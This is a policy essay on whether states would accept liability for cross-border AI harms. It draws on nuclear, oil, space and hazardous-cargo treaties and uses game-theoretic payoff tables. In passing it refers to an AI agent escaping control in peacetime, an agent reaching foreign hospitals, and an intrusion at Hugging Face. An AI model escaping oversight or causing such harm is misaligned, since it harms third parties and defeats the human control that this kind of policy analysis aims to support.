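Governments usually keep military systems out of civilian safety rules. The EU's AI Act excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and the newer nuclear liability treaties cover only peaceful installations. In 1962 diplomats drafted a convention on nuclear-powered ships that also covered warships. The United States and the Soviet Union, which had most of those ships, refused to join, and it never came into force.

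An AI treaty may have to exempt some systems to attract the states with the strongest military programmes. The wording of the exemption matters because the same model can write a tax letter and plan a cyberattack. Genesis, for example, covers national security as well as energy and health. If the treaty exempted every system with a defence purpose, a government could avoid liability by moving a test to its defence ministry. The exemption would also cover the experiments most likely to harm strangers, such as a hacking model with few safeguards. Boutin points out that even lethal and non-lethal systems are hard to separate, since data from a surveillance system may later help to select a target.

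An exemption from the treaty would leave ordinary state responsibility in place, so a government would still owe reparation for breaking the laws of war. But victims of an accidental escape in peacetime would lose strict liability, the waiver of immunity and access to any fund.

Exempting only combat would protect what militaries care about most and still cover people harmed outside combat. Space law does not distinguish between civilian and military objects, and the only claim under its liability treaty concerned a Soviet surveillance satellite. American law also has a precedent in the Foreign Claims Act, which lets military officials pay people hurt abroad by the armed forces' non-combat activities, although payment is discretionary and awards above $100,000 need higher-level approval.

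A closer model is a resolution Congress passed in 1974 to reassure countries whose ports American nuclear-powered warships visit. It declares that the United States will pay for injury and property damage proven to result from an accident in a warship's reactor, unless the accident arises from combat or civil insurrection. Victims do not have to inspect a secret reactor or prove that the Navy was careless. A government could make the same promise about its military AI without waiting for a treaty.

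## Would states accept such liability, and would claims be paid?

Congress made its promise about nuclear-powered warships because foreign governments could keep the ships out of their ports. Without that kind of pressure, states have usually been reluctant to accept liability for accidents abroad. They have negotiated many treaties on the subject since 1960, but most make companies pay, and several never came into force.

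### Sixty years of liability treaties

| Subject | Who pays | Agreed | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space objects | The launching state | 1972 | In force since 1972 |
| Nuclear power | The operator, with some public money | 1960 and 1963 | In force since 1968 and 1977 |
| Oil spills | The shipowner, then companies that receive oil | 1969, revised 1992 | Revised version in force since 1996 |
| Hazardous cargo | The shipowner, then companies that receive the cargo | 1996, revised 2010 | In force from November 2027 |
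| Hazardous waste | The exporter, then the disposer | 1999 | Not in force: 12 of 20 ratifications |
| Industrial accidents on rivers | The operator | 2003 | Not in force: 1 of 16 |
| Antarctic emergencies | The operator, including governments | 2005 | Not in force: 19 of 28 approvals at last count |
| Modified organisms | The operator, mostly under national law | 2010 | In force since 2018 |

Space is the only field in which states have agreed to pay in full for a private company's accident. According to a UK government list, the space liability convention took effect on 1 September 1972, five months after it opened for signature. The closest thing to a general treaty, a 1993 Council of Europe convention on dangerous activities, received nine signatures and no ratifications.

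Most of the liability treaties that work gave something to whoever had to pay. When the space liability treaty was agreed in 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union made almost all launches, and each gained a right to compensation if the other's satellites fell on its territory. Reactor builders got protection from lawsuits under the nuclear treaties. Under the oil spill treaties, tanker owners got a cap on what they owed, and oil companies pay only a small share. According to IOPC Funds' *Explanatory Note* (2025), contributions to the main oil fund for 2024 came to about 4p per tonne of oil.

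Exporters had very little to gain from the hazardous-waste protocol. The UN Treaty Collection's *Basel Protocol on Liability and Compensation* lists 12 parties, of which 11 are in Africa or the Middle East, and most joined as places that might receive waste. Ten European countries signed and none ratified. The river protocol followed a cyanide spill from a Romanian gold mine that poisoned the Tisza in Hungary in 2000. Twenty-four governments signed it, but the UN Treaty Collection's *Protocol on Civil Liability and Compensation for Damage* lists only one party, Hungary. A 2004 EU directive on environmental damage partly overlaps with the protocol, which may partly explain the reluctance to join.

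The hazardous-cargo convention is a problem for this explanation. According to the IMO, the UN's shipping agency, it closely follows the oil model, with strict liability up to a cap, compulsory insurance and a fund paid for by cargo receivers. It should have been about as easy to accept, yet it will have taken 31 years to come into force. Oil is one bulk commodity that a limited number of large companies receive, whereas the newer convention covers more than 2,000 substances, and governments struggled to establish who received how much. A 2010 revision excused receivers of packaged goods from contributing, but the HNS Convention website still listed only 13 member states in June 2026. So a treaty also needs a practical way to work out who owes what, and finding one would be difficult for a levy on AI use.

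The treaty on modified organisms came into force faster because it requires less of states. IISD's *Supplementary Protocol on Liability and Redress for LMOs Enters into Force* (2018) explains that states must make operators respond to damage. The treaty leaves compensation largely to national law. The Biosafety Clearing-House's *The Nagoya* page lists 55 parties. The United States, the largest grower of modified crops, is not a party.

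According to the UK government's *Liability Annex*, all 28 states that adopted the Antarctic annex must approve it, so any one of them can block it. The space convention needed only five ratifications. Eight subjects are too few to prove any theory of why states accept liability, but they suggest that an AI treaty should start with a small group and offer the host states something they want.

### What host and victim states want

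The United States and China, the two largest users of oil and the hosts of the leading AI developers, have largely stayed out of the oil fund. IOPC Funds' *Status of the 1992 Fund Convention and the Supplementary Fund Protocol* (2026) lists 122 member states. The United States is not one of them, and China belongs only for Hong Kong. Both have domestic schemes instead. The United States did join the nuclear compensation pool, partly because its reactor builders wanted legal protection before they sold abroad. AI developers need such protection less, because they already sell in most of the world without it.

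A host state gains tax revenue and strategic advantage from its developers, while much of the harm they cause may fall on other countries. It still has some reasons to accept liability. Its own residents are among the possible victims, and its developers might welcome a treaty that capped the damages they owe and sent all claims to one court.

China has another reason to refuse. Graham Webster of Stanford University, interviewed in *How the OpenAI-Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics of AI Governance* (Hendrix, 2026), says Beijing offers its open models to countries that don't want to depend on American providers. A state guarantee covering every downloaded copy of those models would be expensive.

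States that suffer harm from AI but host no developers want liability, but they also want the technology. During the July intrusion, Hugging Face's staff turned to Chinese open models because safeguards prevented American models from helping with the defence. A country that made such open models expensive to publish could lose access to them. Australia's assistant technology minister, Andrew Charlton, wants the country to influence how companies build frontier models. *Running amok*, by David Wroe and Justin Bassi in Open Forum, calls this a big ask for a middle power.

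### A game between two states

Suppose two countries each host developers that do an expected $100 million of uncompensated harm a year in the other country. In each country, a precaution costing $20 million would halve that harm. A state that accepts liability has reason to require the precaution, and it then pays for the remaining $50 million. Accepting liability therefore costs the state $70 million and saves its neighbour $100 million.

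| Expected yearly cost | B accepts | B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| A accepts | A $70m, B $70m | A $170m, B $0 |
| A refuses | A $0, B $170m | A $100m, B $100m |

Each state saves $70 million by refusing liability, whatever the other does, so both refuse and each bears $100 million. Both would be better off if both accepted, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. States that deal with each other for decades can often escape it by cooperating only as long as the other side does.

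Now suppose one country hosts the leading developers and the other has a small AI industry. The small industry causes only $10 million of harm abroad, and halving that harm would cost $2 million.

| Expected yearly cost | Receiver accepts | Receiver refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Host accepts | Host $70m, receiver $7m | Host $80m, receiver $0 |
| Host refuses | Host $0, receiver $107m | Host $10m, receiver $100m |

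Mutual acceptance still lowers the total, from $110 million to $77 million. But the host's own cost rises from $10 million to $70 million, so it has no reason to agree. If h_out is the harm its developers do abroad, h_in the harm foreign developers do to it, and c the cost of a precaution that halves h_out, the host gains from a mutual agreement only when

h_in > c + h_out / 2

In this example, the host would have to suffer more than $70 million of harm a year from foreign AI. The United States and China may each suffer close to that much from the other's AI, but neither suffers close to that much from Australia's.

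### What could change the host's mind

**Reciprocity** works best between the two big hosts, but only for small claims. In the first game, each state gains $30 million a year from cooperation, which is worth $600 million at a 5% discount rate if it continues forever. A government that cared only about that gain would pay any claim below $600 million and default on anything larger, including the $19 billion shortfall in the earlier example. The Soviet Union fits this pattern, since it paid something for one satellite and nothing for Chernobyl.

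Making **market access** conditional on insurance has worked for tankers. A tanker carrying more than 2,000 tonnes of oil needs a certificate of insurance to enter a port in any of the liability convention's 145 member states, even if it flies the flag of a country that never joined. According to the IOPC Funds, victims can claim directly from the insurer in their own courts. The United States, which is outside the convention, requires similar proof from foreign ships under its own 1990 law, so it would have little basis in principle to object if other countries required it from US AI companies.

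For AI, a country could refuse to let a developer sell there without a certificate of cover. The certificate would have to cover everything the developer does, including tests of unreleased models, or it would leave out accidents like those at Medicare and Hugging Face. Private insurers would cover only a few hundred million dollars, but a host state's guarantee could serve as proof of cover for larger sums. The tanker rules already let a government certify that it will cover its own ships, which is a small precedent.

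In the second game, the threat would work if losing the receiver's market cost the host more than $60 million a year. But the receiver has to be willing to carry it out. A port that turns away an uninsured tanker can buy oil from the next one, whereas a country that turned away the leading AI developers would have few substitutes. Banning the developers also wouldn't stop an escaped agent from reaching the country's hospitals over the internet. A threat from the whole European Union would be much more credible than one from Australia, but even that would do little about open models.

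**Side payments** could close the gap too. If the receiver paid the host between $60 million and $93 million a year, both would be better off than with no agreement. Governments have made such payments before, although it seems unfair for the victim to pay. In 1976 the Netherlands agreed to cover 34% of the cost of reducing the salt that French potash mines discharged into the Rhine. For AI, the payment could be government contracts or cheap electricity for data centres.

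A treaty would make countermeasures easier to justify, because refusing to pay would breach it. But a small country may not be able to use them effectively. In 2007 World Trade Organization arbitrators allowed Antigua to retaliate against the United States by up to $21 million a year in a dispute over online gambling, but years later Antigua still had no settlement.

Receiving states could also set up a compensation fund without the host states. The oil fund pays for damage in member states whatever the tanker's flag, so a similar fund for AI could compensate the hospital in Lyon even if the United States never joined. That would help victims but give the host state no new reason to supervise its developers, unless the fund recovered the money from them.

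### Would a major accident help?

Tran argues that the prospects for cross-border compensation depend on the kind of harm. Private insurers can handle losses when the victims are identifiable and the amount is clear. Slow, diffuse harms, such as biased systems or damage to public knowledge, give each government a reason to leave the cost to others. Agreement is most plausible after a sudden, severe shock, when no state can cope alone. Tran's examples are the International Monetary Fund's role in financial crises and the injury compensation scheme that Covax, the global vaccine programme, set up during the pandemic. The scheme compensated people for serious vaccine injuries without proof of fault, including in countries whose courts barely functioned.

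Covax is a less encouraging precedent than it looks, because vaccine makers would not supply doses until the receiving governments agreed to indemnify them. The countries that needed the vaccines therefore took on the liability, and AI developers could demand the same of countries that depend on their models.

Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations also expects Washington and Beijing not to agree on anything until a major incident forces them to. He told Hendrix that trust between them is very low. Both he and Webster think the two governments' common interest is in stopping criminals and other third parties. Liability for each other's developers would be a harder subject, although the two subjects would overlap if criminals used a Chinese open model against American hospitals.

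The treaty record partly supports this view. The first oil convention came two years after the tanker *Torrey Canyon* broke up off Cornwall in 1967. The cyanide spill in the Tisza also led to a treaty within about three years, but only the victim state ratified it. Disasters seem to get governments to sign treaties, while ratification depends more on what the agreement will cost them.

Tran expects rivalry to make any agreement harder, since the United States and China have different legal systems and reasons to hide what their developers are doing. They might lead separate schemes. The two nuclear conventions were separate in this way until the late 1980s, and victims in a country that belonged to one had no automatic claim over an accident in a country that belonged to the other. Minimum insurance requirements could also exclude poorer countries, and small firms that adapt someone else's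 model may be unable to bear the liability that a reactor operator can. Tran favours layers of strict liability, insurance and shared funds but deliberately does not propose an institution.

### Compensation in current AI agreements

The main international agreements on AI contain almost nothing about paying foreign victims.

The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, comes closest to making states liable for harm done by private AI. Members must provide effective remedies when AI systems violate human rights. Each member does this through its own legal system, so the convention does not make one state pay for harm in another. It exempts national security and most research on systems that are not yet in use, and lets members choose how to apply it to private companies.

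The voluntary White House Accord of September 2026 creates no right to compensation. Britain wants to use its G20 presidency in 2027 to agree a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office announced on 30 November that this would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Compensation is not on that list, but a duty to disclose incidents would let some victims find out whom to claim from.

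In 2025, the European Commission withdrew a proposed directive that would have made it easier to sue over AI, even though EU members share a court and many laws.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the campaigners at If Anyone Builds It, aims to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It has no clause on compensation. If a state broke the rules, a council could order more monitoring, make the state give up hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, members could sabotage or bomb the equipment. They would have to limit harm to civilians where practical, but the draft provides nothing for bystanders injured in an attack, and the country attacked could not retaliate. A real treaty would need to specify who pays for a mistaken strike.

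A liability treaty could borrow the draft's rule on chip sales, under which countries outside the agreement generally couldn't buy AI chips from its members. If chip-making countries sold only to states that had accepted liability, most hosts would find it very hard to refuse. The rule would probably put the least pressure on the United States, whose companies design the leading chips.

### Would a claim be paid?

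A state that has accepted liability may still avoid paying. The victim has to find out which model caused the harm, obtain the developer's records, prove the size of the loss and then collect the money.

**Tracing** harm to the wrong source can be dangerous. Open Forum reports that before OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face suspected a deliberate attack by a frontier lab, presumably a Chinese one. A government in the same position could have accused the wrong country. The oil fund avoids much of this difficulty because a claimant has to prove only that the oil came from a tanker, not which one. After tar washed up along Israel's coast in 2021, the fund accepted claims without establishing which ship was responsible. An AI fund could similarly pay whenever the evidence showed that some AI agent had caused the harm.

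Logs are usually kept in the host state, and the developer may have reason to delete them. The superintelligence draft would give international inspectors access to a suspected site within 24 hours, once a majority of a 15-member council voted for it. A liability treaty could use the same procedure after an accident. It could also let a tribunal presume that missing logs would have supported the victim, which would remove the advantage of deleting them.

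**Valuing the loss** is slow even for familiar kinds of damage. After a tanker spilled fuel oil off Singapore in June 2024, government agencies claimed S$18.4 million for their response. By November 2025 the oil fund had approved about S$2.8 million and was still assessing the rest, according to ISCO's *Summary of the IOPC Funds Governing bodies meetings*. Pricing a stolen credential or a week without hospital records will be harder. The oil rules also cover reasonable measures against a grave and imminent threat, even if no oil escapes, and an AI treaty could likewise pay for shutting out an agent before it did any damage.

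Collecting compensation is the least certain step. When the International Court of Justice ruled for Nicaragua in 1986, the United States rejected the judgment and vetoed a Security Council resolution calling for compliance. Nicaragua dropped its claim for damages in 1991 after a change of government. Albania owed Britain about £844,000 for ships damaged by mines in the Corfu Channel and settled only in 1992, 43 years after the award. The deal also returned Albanian gold held at the Bank of England.

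Iraq is the main example of a state paying a huge sum unwillingly. After it invaded Kuwait in 1990, the Security Council took a share of its oil revenue and paid victims about $52 billion, finishing in 2022. The Council could do this because Iraq had lost a war and no permanent member protected it. The United States and China could each veto a similar measure against themselves.

These obstacles multiply. Suppose a foreign hospital loses $100 million. It has a 60% chance of identifying the developer and then a 70% chance of getting the evidence it needs. The tribunal would accept half the loss, and there is an even chance that the host state pays. The hospital's expected compensation is

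$100m × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.5 = $10.5m

| Rules | Expected compensation |
|---|---|
| Treaty with no money set aside | $10.5m |
| Money set aside in advance | $21m |
| Money set aside, and proof only that some AI agent did it (90% likely) | $45m |

The probabilities are invented, but they show why money held in advance and easier proof matter. A host that expects to pay about a tenth of the harm also has a financial reason to require only precautions that cost less than a tenth of the harm they prevent. A shared pool would not fix this by itself, since the host might pay no more than its usual contribution even after a developer it hosts caused an accident.

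### When no one could pay

A state can be judgment-proof too, and making it liable for more than it can or will pay changes nothing. Iraq took three decades to pay $52 billion in compensation for its invasion of Kuwait, so the most that can be collected on a single international claim may be far below what a rich country could afford in theory. Other states could contribute through guarantees or a pool, but a worldwide disaster would damage all their finances at once.

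In the worst case, everyone in the host state would die too, so a government that believed this was likely would not need the threat of liability to make it act. Even then, a government that counted only the harm to its own people would undervalue the danger, since Americans are about 4% of the world's population but the United States would receive a much larger share of the profits from continuing to develop AI.

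For losses of this kind, governments have to rely on controls that apply before an accident. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that the United States and China lead a coalition to ban training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor the world's AI chips. They expect most other countries to follow if those two agree, but acknowledge that the political will does not yet exist.
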